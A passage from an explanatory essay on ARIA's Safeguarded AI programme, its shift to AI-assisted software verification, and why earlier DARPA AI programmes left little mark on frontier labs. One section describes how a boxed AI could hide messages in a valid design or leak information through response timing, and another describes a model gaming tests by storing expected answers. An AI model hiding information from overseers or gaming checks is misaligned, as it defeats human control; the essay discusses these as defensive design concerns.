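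The dispute is over whether people can write models broad enough to be true and still narrow enough to prove something useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool called Hypothesis, attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called the idea that such models are feasible "risible". His view seems too pessimistic for batteries and brakes, where engineers have long worked with safety margins, but it is much more convincing for anything that depends on what particular people will do.

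DNA synthesis falls somewhere in between. Ammann argues that you could show a virus is harmless without simulating a human body, by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also ban some useful gene therapies, and it would miss a route to harm that Dickson had already mentioned, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, would instead have a safety board list approved sequences and prove only that the machine makes nothing else. That is far easier to prove, because the board would handle all the difficult biology.

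Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That may be true, but people cannot audit a model contained in the weights of a superhuman AI. Their better argument is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and this one requires people to write them down, so a regulator can dispute a specific figure such as 0.25.

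The monitor provides some protection if the figure is wrong. In the heatwave, the risk level would rise in about 40 of 100 steps instead of the expected 25. If the model were right, a count that high would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, so the monitor could reasonably switch to the backup. But the monitor can detect problems only in what it measures, and the backup relies on its own world model, which might also be wrong in the heatwave.

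Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. ε is itself an estimate, and a proof checker cannot confirm that it is correct.

### Writing down harm

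Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful chatbot advice would need a detailed model of what happens after someone follows the advice, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. An easier measure can stand in for harm, but a capable AI may satisfy it without avoiding the harm. For example, a hospital scheduling system required to keep complaints low could make complaining difficult.

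Ammann's answer is to specify less. Listing the voltages and frequencies that a grid controller must never allow doesn't require a general theory of human welfare. Writing rules for a whole machine instead of its parts also helps. Nobody can define exactly what it means for a car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "do not hit anyone" makes sense as a rule for the car. AI could look for gaps in a draft specification by producing strange situations that satisfy it.

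Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. Much of what people now use AI for is therefore outside its scope.

Even on a grid, someone has to choose the acceptable probability of harm and decide who bears the risk. ARIA funded six teams to work on questions like these. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, for example, studied how to combine different people's preferences about safety. Regulators already set risk limits in other engineering fields, but proving that a system meets a limit doesn't show that the limit is acceptable.

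### How large a system can anyone verify?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, so their conclusions may not apply to the real program. Ammann largely agrees about large models, but replies that the plan never required verifying them. The AI in the box can be any size because the checker examines only its outputs.

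That answers the objection as Hatfield-Dodds put it, but the controller may also be a neural network. Verification tools could not handle the full laser scanner on the small racing car in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, and a national grid has far more inputs. Short time limits and backup controllers make the proofs easier. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that world models will be simpler than the systems they are used to check, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well, though they admit this will vary by domain.

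The plan relied on AI to do most of the work. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until superintelligence arrived, which would be too late. Ammann was more hopeful about both. She noted that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems in formal language, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

The systems that use Lean have since gone well beyond those figures on proofs. Generating proofs was perhaps the most speculative part of the plan in 2024, and it is now the best supported. But AI got good at proofs partly because a checker can immediately detect its mistakes. World models have no equivalent checker to flag the error when an engineer writes 0.25 and the true figure is 0.4.

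### The AI that designs the controller

A certificate for the battery controller covers what the batteries do, but not the general-purpose AI that designed it. For example, that AI could hide a message or instructions in a design that still meets the specification.

Ammann proposes to require a second proof, showing that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so its response would convey at most one bit of information. This requirement is hard to meet because most engineering problems have many good solutions. The designers would need a strict rule for ranking them, and the AI would have to prove that its answer came first. Ammann would accept a looser limit where necessary. For example, if 1,024 battery schedules were all acceptable, the AI's choice among them could carry ten bits. One reader of her post pointed out that the AI's response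 time could carry information too.

She presents the approach as containment. It would not give an AI good goals. It is meant for systems that are too dangerous to use directly but cannot yet discover new physics. Each application would be narrow, so the approach would become general only as people repeated the process for other areas, such as grids, supply chains and drug trials.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such an arrangement would last. He argues that machine learning will outperform explicit software at many tasks, and that turning a tool into an agent takes only a simple loop that prompts it for the next action and then carries that action out. Omohundro replies that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns only solutions with proofs could solve anything people want solved. That is hard to reconcile with Ammann's view of chatbots. People want help with many problems they cannot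 state formally.

In his comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to powerful general AI to argue that it matters. This criticism is fair, because a verified controller for the grid doesn't stop a company from releasing an unrestricted AI to the public. The controller does make the grid safer whatever happens elsewhere, and Ammann reasonably counts that as protection against hostile AI as well as accidents.

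### An agreement to use gatekeepers

Dalrymple hoped a successful demonstration would persuade scientists, and then governments and companies, to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the world was well defended against dangerous systems. ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, said in the program's announcement that a proof of concept would "materially change how we think about AI safety" (ARIA, 2024).

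Dalrymple's thesis includes a simple game to show why rivals might agree. Two players each choose between gatekeepers and mainstream AI. He assumes that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 0.6% for gatekeepers, but that a player using it beats a more careful rival 95% of the time. Gatekeepers would deliver about 17% of the economic value of unrestricted AI for ten years, after which the restrictions could end. On a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and winning the race safely with mainstream AI is worth 1, each player can expect:

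| | Rival uses gatekeepers | Rival uses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| **You use gatekeepers** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **You use mainstream AI** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does better by using gatekeepers if its rival does, so an agreement to use them would hold without anyone to enforce it. But if the rival doesn't use them, the player does better by racing, so it should choose gatekeepers only if it is at least 57% sure that the rival will.

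The result depends heavily on the 50% figure, which Dalrymple chose to represent minimal confidence either way, not as a forecast. With his other numbers unchanged, a player who puts the risk of catastrophe below about a third does better with mainstream AI whatever the rival does. The agreement would therefore appeal mainly to people who are already very worried. Demonstrating a verified power grid would do little to change how worried anyone is, but it could raise the 17% figure by showing that gatekeepers give up less value than people suppose.

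Certificates might help rivals trust each other, since they could check each other's proofs, just as nuclear treaties rely on inspections. Dickson objects that the machine in front of the inspector may differ from the one the proof describes. Users who reach an AI over the internet have no way to tell whether it matches its proof. Ammann replies that cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware could tie each proof to its system. That might work, but rivals would first have to agree to install the hardware and let others inspect it. By May 2026, Ammann had concluded that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers was becoming less likely.

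## Why did Safeguarded AI change course, and what has it produced?

The machine learning team was the first part of the plan that Dalrymple cut. ARIA had told applicants that the winner of the £18 million award would start in early 2026 and work until the program ended in December 2027. Dalrymple stopped the competition in November 2025 because he now thought many of the AI skills his plan needed would arrive "by default", so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop them. He told ARIA that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected at the time. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI can complete, had also exceeded his forecasts for four or five models in a row.

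In the first half of 2026, ARIA also dropped the second round of TA3 (Applications), for a different reason. The round would have paid for working products in areas such as energy grids, and was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. Ammann's team had thought companies might not make the riskiest models openly available, but by 2026 it considered that hypothesis false. The existing pilot projects could finish, but most would have no next phase.

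Dalrymple then became a technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. ARIA also had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who had run PPAML and the secure-software program HACMS at DARPA.

Dalrymple has since moved further from his original argument than Ammann has. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%. According to the episode's AI-written summary, he believes China's drive to make its own advanced chips has ended any hope of countries agreeing to slow down. In the game from his 2024 thesis, a player who thinks catastrophe is that unlikely has no reason to choose gatekeepers. The comparison is rough because his estimate covers everything he expects to happen, though he no longer expects the world to adopt gatekeepers.

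### The new plan

Ammann's May 2026 thesis starts from the problem that AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it. She moved the £18 million to tools for checking it, and renumbered the technical areas:

| 2024 plan | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| TA1 (Scaffolding) | TA1 (Tooling): theory, infrastructure, human-AI interaction and sociotechnical integration |
| TA2 (Machine Learning) | Cancelled |
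| TA3 (Applications) | TA2 (Applications), starting with cybersecurity |

The advertised sums now exceed the program's budget, which is still £59 million. The earlier calls that went ahead offered up to £27.5 million. The £18 million and a new £20 million cybersecurity call bring that to £65.5 million. Either some calls paid out less than they offered or the sums overlap.

Dalrymple's first plan concentrated on controllers for physical systems, but the toolkit is now also meant to help people verify software and computer chips, and audit groups of AI agents. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the theory work to the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis of most business databases. She wants an equally general way to store uncertain knowledge, with AI agents as its main users.

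Existing proof software was designed for people, who keep their proofs in text files. Suppose one AI agent proves that a power line never overloads, assuming that a battery releases at most 50 megawatts, while another agent raises the battery's limit to 60. The two edits are in different files, so ordinary version-control software would accept both. Ammann wants a database that can require a proof with each change. It would reject this combination, identify the failed assumption, and recheck only the results that depend on the battery. Each agent would work on its own copy, so many could try different proofs at once.

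### What the program has produced

ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, of which 15 were active and seven closed by August 2026, according to Ammann's list. Nine of the titles use terms from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine. Ammann hopes it will let different kinds of model fit together. Together, the teams are supposed to produce a single definition of the program's languages. It was due in September 2026 and would run to hundreds of pages, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

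*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), which ARIA partly funded, extends the kind of certificate that bounded the chance of a blackout. That certificate showed that something bad would probably never happen. Engineers also want to know that something good will keep happening, for example that the grid's risk level will keep returning to 0 or below. The paper shows how to prove this in two steps.

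The first step is to find a set of states that the system will probably never leave, and to prove a limit on the chance that it does. In the blackout example, the set contains every level below 10, and the function *V* already showed that the chance of leaving it is at most 1 in 59,049. The second step is to prove that the good thing is certain to keep happening if the system stays in the set. The level's average change per step is

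0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5

so a grid that avoids a blackout always drifts back down. Together, the two steps show that the level keeps returning to 0 or below forever with probability at least 1 − 1/59,049, or about 99.998%.

The paper also proves that a suitable set always exists. With the right set, the proven figure can be as close as desired to the true probability, and in a system with finitely many states the two can be equal. However, the proof doesn't show engineers how to find such a set. The paper suggests algebraic methods for the search and leaves machine learning to future work.

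The applications work has produced fewer results that outsiders can check. The start-up HASH leads a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, where a bad decision could leave patients without medicine. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the uses that looked most promising. HASH is now working with companies to build and test systems. Ammann's team describes this as research in progress and has not reported any controller running with a certificate.

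The software is also at an early stage. Dalrymple described Kolm, a proof database that will work alongside Lean, and expected usable tools by the end of 2027. If he is right, the program will end just as outsiders can start relying on its main product.

### The cybersecurity competition

In May 2026, Ammann offered £20 million to find out how large a piece of security-critical software people can verify with AI's help. She wanted to start with security partly because attackers have AI too. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, while fixing them one at a time leaves others for attackers to find. Software is also easier to model than a power grid, because the code already describes most of what the system will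 do.

Ammann planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one "red team" to attack their work. In each eight-week sprint, a blue team would spend six weeks building and verifying a component. The red team would then try to break it for a week, and the last week would be for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. Teams would own their software but have to publish their specifications and proofs.

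One suggested target is a system that manages access to a private network built with WireGuard, a common tool for encrypted connections. The proof would need a rule that always holds, such as "a device has the key to a server only if the policy allows it". An empty network satisfies this rule. If the team also proves that adding a device, changing a key, changing the policy and removing a device all preserve the rule, then it holds after any sequence of these changes. Suppose the code for removing a laptop deletes it from the policy but leaves the key in place. The proof then fails at that operation, which reveals the security hole.

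The rule is still too simple for a real network, where the message cancelling a key takes time to arrive, so someone has to decide how long an old key may keep working. The suggested proof would also assume that WireGuard's encryption is sound and that the system identifies users correctly, so it would not rule out access by a thief with a stolen login. Ammann wants the red team to look for gaps like these.

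The plan was to choose the first teams by 31 July and start work on 1 September. On 3 December, Ammann's team still expected to announce the winners "in the coming months". It was accepting further blue-team proposals and reviewing them quarterly, instead of roughly monthly as originally planned. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed only the blue-team track as open, so ARIA may already have chosen its red team.

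A delay would reduce how much teams can do because the projects must end in November 2027. A team that started on time could fit in about seven sprints and would now be finishing its second, while one that starts in March would have time for only four.

### Was the forecast right?

Dalrymple was right about proofs, as Lean-based systems that ARIA did not have to train solved long-open problems in 2026. The £18 million team would have spent that year competing with models that were improving quickly at one of its central tasks.

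The evidence for verified software is good, though less spectacular. In a 2025 benchmark that Ammann cites, researchers gave language models 12,504 written specifications and asked for code that met each one, with a proof that it did. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in a verified form of Rust, and 27% in Lean. Later models are probably better, but the benchmark supplies the specifications, and writing them is often the hardest part of a real project.

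In early 2026, the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, into Lean. It proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data, as Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. The AI had no special training in proofs. The theorem would also be true of a program that copied every file without making it smaller, and it doesn't cover a file that an attacker writes by hand to expand until it fills the computer's memory. Engineers would need further specifications to rule out both problems.

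ARIA's sprints depend on AI making verification much faster. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or 344 lines per person per year. At that rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. To verify a 5,000-line component in that time, they would need AI to make them about 30 times faster.

Some of the most important verification still takes years. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains seL4's proofs, announced in August that it had completed seL4's security proofs for a common type of Arm processor. A serious security claim involves several separate properties. Proofcraft proved in 2024 that the code does what its specification requires, in 2025 that applications cannot tamper with data without permission, and in 2026 that they cannot read data without permission. The announcement does not credit AI, so it is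 little evidence of how fast a team using AI could work.

The forecast has less support for writing world models, which Dalrymple's original team would also have had to help with. AI can clearly assist with the surrounding mathematics. ChatGPT helped develop the theory and design the experiments for *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), which presents a way to detect when a running system no longer fits its certificate. The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. This matters because a test with a small chance of error each time will eventually raise one if engineers repeat it forever.

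A simple version of such a monitor works like a bet against the world model. In the blackout example, the monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.6 whenever the risk level rises, and multiplies it by 0.8 whenever the level falls. If the model is right, the score stays the same on average:

0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1

The chance that the score ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000. During the heatwave, when the true probability of a rise is 0.4, it typically passes 1,000 after about 130 steps. The monitor can show that 0.25 is wrong, but only once the grid is running, so it doesn't help anyone choose the right figure beforehand.

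Private investors are also starting to fund verification. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that Sequent, a London start-up whose AI tool searches for proofs that software follows its safety rules, has raised $2.2 million. That is less than ARIA offers a single blue team, so public money still matters.

### A quick adaptation or a retreat?

ARIA can reasonably present the change as good management. It stopped paying for something that was about to become available anyway, and moved the money to open tools that frontier labs could use without redesigning their models. Dalrymple hopes labs will train AI on problems from the toolkit. If a lab rewards a model for writing a sorting program that passes five tests, the model can write code that stores the five answers. If the lab instead requires a proof that the program sorts every possible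 list, that code would get no reward, though the model could still exploit a careless specification.

So far, adoption is only planned. Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann names a lab that trains on the tools. Labs can already train on Lean, so ARIA's toolkit will have to offer something more, perhaps ready-made models of uncertain physical systems.

A less favourable reading is slightly inaccurate in saying that the program gave up changing how AI is built and now verifies what AI produces. The first plan always left the most powerful models opaque, but its gatekeepers would have changed how people used them. ARIA has largely dropped that ambition. A verified firewall makes a power station harder to attack, but it doesn't limit what an AI company releases.

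Better frontier models also cannot replace everything the cancelled work would have provided. TA2 (Machine Learning) would have put a well-governed non-profit in charge of the AI that designed controllers, and the second round of TA3 (Applications) would have tested the results on real equipment. Without them, nobody in the program has to show that a complete gatekeeper works. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and the theory teams are still working on models of physical systems. But the new money for applications is going to cybersecurity, which fits the second reading better.

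Ammann leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which nobody can settle before the program ends. She also asks how quickly verification can spread beyond cybersecurity, and whether that will justify another call for applications in 2027. ARIA would have to decide early that year, because a call that opened in the summer would leave the winners only a few months. If it funds a verified controller for a grid or a supply chain, the cybersecurity work will look like a first step towards the original goal.

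Her question about who will maintain the tools is more relevant to whether ARIA adapted well. A frontier lab training its models on the toolkit, or a company paying engineers to maintain it, would be good evidence that ARIA put the £18 million in the right place. If ARIA is still the only organisation paying for the tools in December 2027, it will have given up the gatekeeper demonstration for software that few people use.

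## Why did the earlier programs leave so little mark on mainstream deep learning?

Safeguarded AI has another year to run, but XAI and PPAML ended long enough ago to judge. Several reasons could plausibly explain why neither changed how frontier labs build models, and each implies something different about what should have happened during the programs.

### Too little money

XAI received about $11 million in fiscal 2017. That year Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.6 billion on research and development and $13.2 billion on capital equipment such as data centres. Only part of this was for AI, but the research and development spending alone was about 1,500 times XAI's budget. The gap has since grown. In February 2026, Alphabet told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion of capital spending that year, mostly on computing. That is roughly 8,000 times Safeguarded AI's average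 budget of about $22 million a year.

The most important idea of 2017 was cheap to develop, so these ratios don't show that the outcome was inevitable. In June 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They trained the larger of their two translation models in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, spent about $30 million in total that year, while XAI had over $17 million for 2018. A program of XAI's size could have afforded to discover something like the transformer.

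Testing a new design at full scale soon became much more expensive. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $12 million. DARPA (2019) requested $26 million for XAI in fiscal 2020, or about $2 million for each of its twelve teams, so one training run cost as much as funding a team for more than five years. According to DARPA's *AI Next*, the AI Next campaign's $2 billion also had to cover some 50 programs, an average of about $40 million each over several years.

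Companies spent so much partly because neural networks were already working, so the spending gap is a result of deep learning's success as well as a possible cause of it. Lack of money is probably a bigger obstacle for CLARA now than it was for XAI in 2017.

### Bad timing

XAI's teams started work a month before the transformer appeared, and their plans focused on image networks and game-playing agents. This helps explain why the program's toolkit still deals mostly with images.

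But other researchers who also started with image networks did better. Chris Olah's group at Google and the XAI-funded MIT group behind network dissection both moved on to language models. XAI's managers were also free to redirect money, and they had time to do so because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, halfway through the program.

Timing was probably not the main problem, or later programs would have done better. DARPA invited proposals for ANSR five years after the transformer appeared, and there is no sign that a frontier lab has changed its designs because of the program. ANSR is recent, though, so this is weaker evidence than the history of XAI.

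### Explaining finished models

Most of XAI's work was on post-hoc explanation, which leaves the model unchanged. This limited what the work could achieve, because it could not directly change how anyone trains models. However, the program also funded work that did change training, which should have had more influence if post-hoc explanation was the mistake.

Methods that designers had to choose before training had less influence on mainstream deep learning. The labs have nothing obviously like two of them, Oregon State's reward bars and UT Dallas's mix of probability and logic. Network dissection, the most influential method, needed only a finished network.

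A lab can try a new inspection method on a model it already has and drop it the next day if it doesn't help, but trying a new training method means risking an expensive run. Adopting the approaches in PPAML and ANSR would have been an even bigger change, since both programs aimed to replace some or all of the network. If XAI had concentrated on training, it might have changed how labs build models, but it would probably have been less likely to produce anything they would use.

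### No lab waiting for the results

In 2016, DARPA chose intelligence analysis and autonomous systems as XAI's problem areas because both mattered to the military. Its managers also had other users in mind, and a DARPA presentation from November 2017 lists medicine, finance, law and transport alongside defence. But the intended users, such as doctors and intelligence analysts, use AI that somebody else has trained, and none of them would decide how to build a frontier model.

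With users like these, the results would be expected to spread within the military but not beyond it, and that is roughly what happened to the software. The Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a short profile on the website of the Pentagon's testing office, suggests that military testers at least knew about the program. Another Pentagon office later adopted the toolkit.

Olah's group and the MIT group started from similar research, but Olah worked inside companies that went on to train frontier models, so his colleagues could apply what he learned to the next model. The MIT researchers had to publish their work and depended on people at the labs reading their papers. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the history of these programs, though it involves only one pair of groups, and Olah's may have had better ideas.

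DARPA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. To plan AI Forge, it held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. It promises university teams access to frontier-scale models and computing, and plans to update its list of research problems every six months. But helping to choose the problems doesn't give companies a commercial reason to use the answers, and DARPA acknowledges that companies neglect these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff".

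A partner in industry would not have rescued every project either. Pyro had Uber's backing and still remained a specialist tool.

### No contest to win

A shared test can change a field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) recalls a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others used statistical methods that needed much more computation. Sutton reports that the statistical methods won, and that statistics came to dominate language research over the following decades. This account simplifies the history somewhat, because Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon system that met DARPA's target in 1976, combined heavy search with a great deal of hand-entered knowledge about words and pronunciation.

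XAI probably reduced its influence by dropping its common test problems, which ruled out a contest like this. But a benchmark helps an alternative to neural networks only if the alternative can outperform them on it. Machine Common Sense had good benchmarks, but one of them, HellaSwag, ended up showing how capable ordinary language models had become.

### Worse performance, and the bitter lesson

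Labs may have ignored the alternatives because they didn't work as well as neural networks. If so, we would expect people to have adopted them wherever they did work well, and this fits the history closely. Probabilistic programs caught on in epidemiology and proof checkers in mathematics, but neither replaced neural networks for recognising photographs or holding a conversation.

The alternatives may have performed worse because they are inferior in principle, or because they lacked suitable hardware or enough people to improve them. A government could help with hardware and people, so it matters which explanation is right.

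Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the approach itself is at fault. His "bitter lesson" from 70 years of AI research is that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if the available computing power were fixed. Adding their own knowledge then improves results quickly and feels satisfying. But over slightly longer than a typical project, computing becomes much cheaper and the general method overtakes theirs.

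Suppose a team's handwritten rules let its system match a general method that uses eight times as much computing power. If the power available to the general method doubles every year, the team's advantage lasts three years. In a four-year program, the team would still be ahead at the midpoint but behind by the end.

Sutton's best-known examples are chess and Go. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly through massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods such as search and learning, and he warns against building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects and multiple agents. DARPA had launched Machine Common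 Sense only months earlier, and the program's work on infant knowledge covered much the same topics.

PPAML also fits the pattern, because every probabilistic program contains knowledge that somebody wrote by hand. The third wave of AI that DARPA hoped for, built on explicit models of the world, fits it too.

However, the examples Sutton chose all concern performance. DARPA (2018) complained that deep learning needed a lot of high-quality data, adapted poorly to change, offered few guarantees and could not explain its results. More computation has improved adaptability much more than guarantees. A design with stronger guarantees could be the right choice for controlling a nuclear reactor even if it lost every contest Sutton describes.

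The bitter lesson doesn't count against formal verification either. A language model that works with Lean searches for proofs and can learn from whether the checker accepts them, and search and learning are the two methods Sutton recommends.

### The hardware lottery

In her essay on what she calls the hardware lottery, Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

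Neural networks are her main example. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had both convolutional networks and backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training them, but most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Training a network is largely a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers, which involves many simple calculations that a suitable chip can do at the same time. Ordinary processors worked through instructions one after another and had to wait for data from memory. Graphics chips, designed for games and films, happened to be good at doing these calculations in parallel. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

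Before that, symbolic AI had been the lucky approach. Its researchers had LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to logic, and some of the era's specialised computers were designed to run them. DARPA helped fund one of these computers, the Connection Machine, whose maker went bankrupt after the agency's funding ended.

Once an approach wins, hardware companies design chips for it. Hooker reports that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Its maker also needs demand for the chip's intended use to last more than three years, so it is safer to design for established kinds of model. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar concern that chips built for transformers may lead researchers to neglect text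 diffusion, which gradually refines a whole passage instead of writing one word at a time. DARPA could not easily have fixed this with a program like XAI, because XAI's first four years of funding would have covered only one or two new chips and left nothing for research.

The hardware lottery explains part of what happened to PPAML. Markov chain Monte Carlo runs its steps in sequence, and a probabilistic program may follow a different path each time it runs. Both are a poor fit for chips that work best when doing the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. But the newer probabilistic languages ran on PyTorch and TensorFlow, which gave them access to the same chips that deep learning used. Their users still had to write the model themselves, and better hardware would not have changed that.

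Symbolic AI is also a problem for the theory, since it had the better tools for decades and still could not cope with the messiness of the real world. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. In 2020 she suspected that larger networks were bringing diminishing returns. One image network had nearly twice as many weights as its predecessor, but its accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Language models have since improved greatly with scale, which makes it harder to attribute their success to lucky hardware.

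### How an early lead becomes permanent

A technology can also win because it got ahead first. The economist Brian Arthur gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. Once clearly more drivers use one side, everyone has a reason to choose it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) points out that many technologies behave similarly, because people improve them as they use them. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

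The danger is that everyone may settle on the worse technology. In an example from Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B is better once more than 30 people use it. This happens if each adopter adds 0.1 to A's payoff or 0.3 to B's:

| People already using the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
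|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |

The first person chooses A because it gives 10 and B gives 4. The next person also chooses A, which now gives 10.1, while B still gives 4. After 50 people have each made this sensible choice, a newcomer gets 15 from A, which is less than the 19 that B would give if all 50 had chosen it. B still gives only 4 because nobody has used it.

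A government could pay people to use B, but the total cost rises as A gets further ahead. At the start, the first person would need a subsidy of 6, and each later person would need slightly less. After 20 people and a total of 63, B would match A without a subsidy. If the government waited until 50 people used A, it would have to subsidise 37 people at a total cost of about 207, even if A stopped improving. If the program ran out of money after ten people adopted B, B's payoff would be 7, and the next person would choose A.

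In Arthur's full model, people with different preferences arrive in random order and choose a technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows how to calculate the lead at which the market locks in. Suppose half the people prefer A by 3.5 points, the other half prefer B by the same amount, and each user adds one point to the payoff of the technology they choose. Once A leads by four users, even people who prefer B choose A, so B never recovers. A and B start with equal chances of winning, but a lead of two users raises A's chance to 75%.

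Cowan (1990) applied this theory to nuclear power, where light-water reactors had a large head start. The theory also seems to fit deep learning. Each new user of neural networks adds to the demand for better chips and software, and students learn the methods that employers want.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that people often get trapped like this. If adopters know the payoffs and expect more than 30 people to join, they will choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, nobody has made an avoidable mistake. A company that owned B could also pay the early users and recover the cost later. People often cite the victory of VHS over Betamax as a case of an inferior technology winning by luck, but Liebowitz and Margolis find that VHS tapes recorded for longer, which buyers cared about.

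This objection is serious for AI because nobody knows the payoffs in B's column. Nobody has shown that hybrids of learning and logic would catch up if they received as much investment as neural networks. Frontier labs could afford to find out, and would profit from a more capable design. Several rich competitors have stayed with neural networks, so they probably don't expect to find a better design.

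The objection is weaker for safety. If a verifiable design protected the public from accidents, the lab that paid to develop it would receive only part of the benefit, so the lab might reasonably decide not to develop it even if it knew the payoffs.

### Did the programs fail at all?

DARPA could fairly reply that XAI was never meant to change how frontier labs build models. Gunning wanted it to give practitioners more options, and PPAML was meant to make probabilistic models easier to write. Both programs made real progress, so OpenAI's lack of interest would be an odd reason to call either a failure.

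Some of the programs' influence may also have spread through the researchers they funded, which is hard to trace. Noah Goodman, who led PPAML's team at Stanford, later helped devise STaR, a way to train a language model on the reasoning that led it to correct answers. PPAML gets no credit for this and may not deserve any, since he might have done the same work without it. To find out, someone could compare how much the researchers DARPA funded and those whose proposals it narrowly rejected went on to shape frontier models. Until then, any estimate of the programs' influence could be too low.

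This defence works better for XAI and PPAML than for AI Next, which DARPA did present as the way beyond deep learning.

### Which causes have the best evidence

With only a handful of programs and no control group, any ranking involves judgement. From strongest to weakest, the evidence supports these explanations:

1. The alternatives performed worse at what labs wanted. This is the only explanation that also accounts for where people did adopt them. Sutton gives the best account of why they were worse. Unsuitable hardware made things harder for PPAML, while lock-in is plausible but nobody has tested it.
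2. No frontier lab was waiting for the results. This best explains why XAI's useful ideas had so little direct effect on the labs, though a lab would still have turned down a less capable model.
3. XAI mostly explained finished models. This certainly limited the program, but PPAML and ANSR did not have the same limitation and changed frontier models no more than XAI did.
4. Budgets were too small. In 2017 a modest budget could still pay for a major discovery. The case is much stronger for programs that started after 2020, when testing a design at the scale of a frontier model cost more than most teams received.
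5. There was no common benchmark. This made it harder to choose between explanation methods, but the benchmarks in Machine Common Sense did not help an alternative to win.
6. The timing was bad. Olah's group and the MIT group both started with image networks and successfully moved to language models, so the arrival of the transformer did not doom work that began before it.

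## When has public money changed how a technology is built?

A government could fix some of these problems, for example by finding a customer for the results or paying for a full-size test. Five cases from other times and technologies help show whether that works. They range from a cheap Canadian research network to a reactor design derived from those in US Navy submarines.

### Canada's support for neural networks

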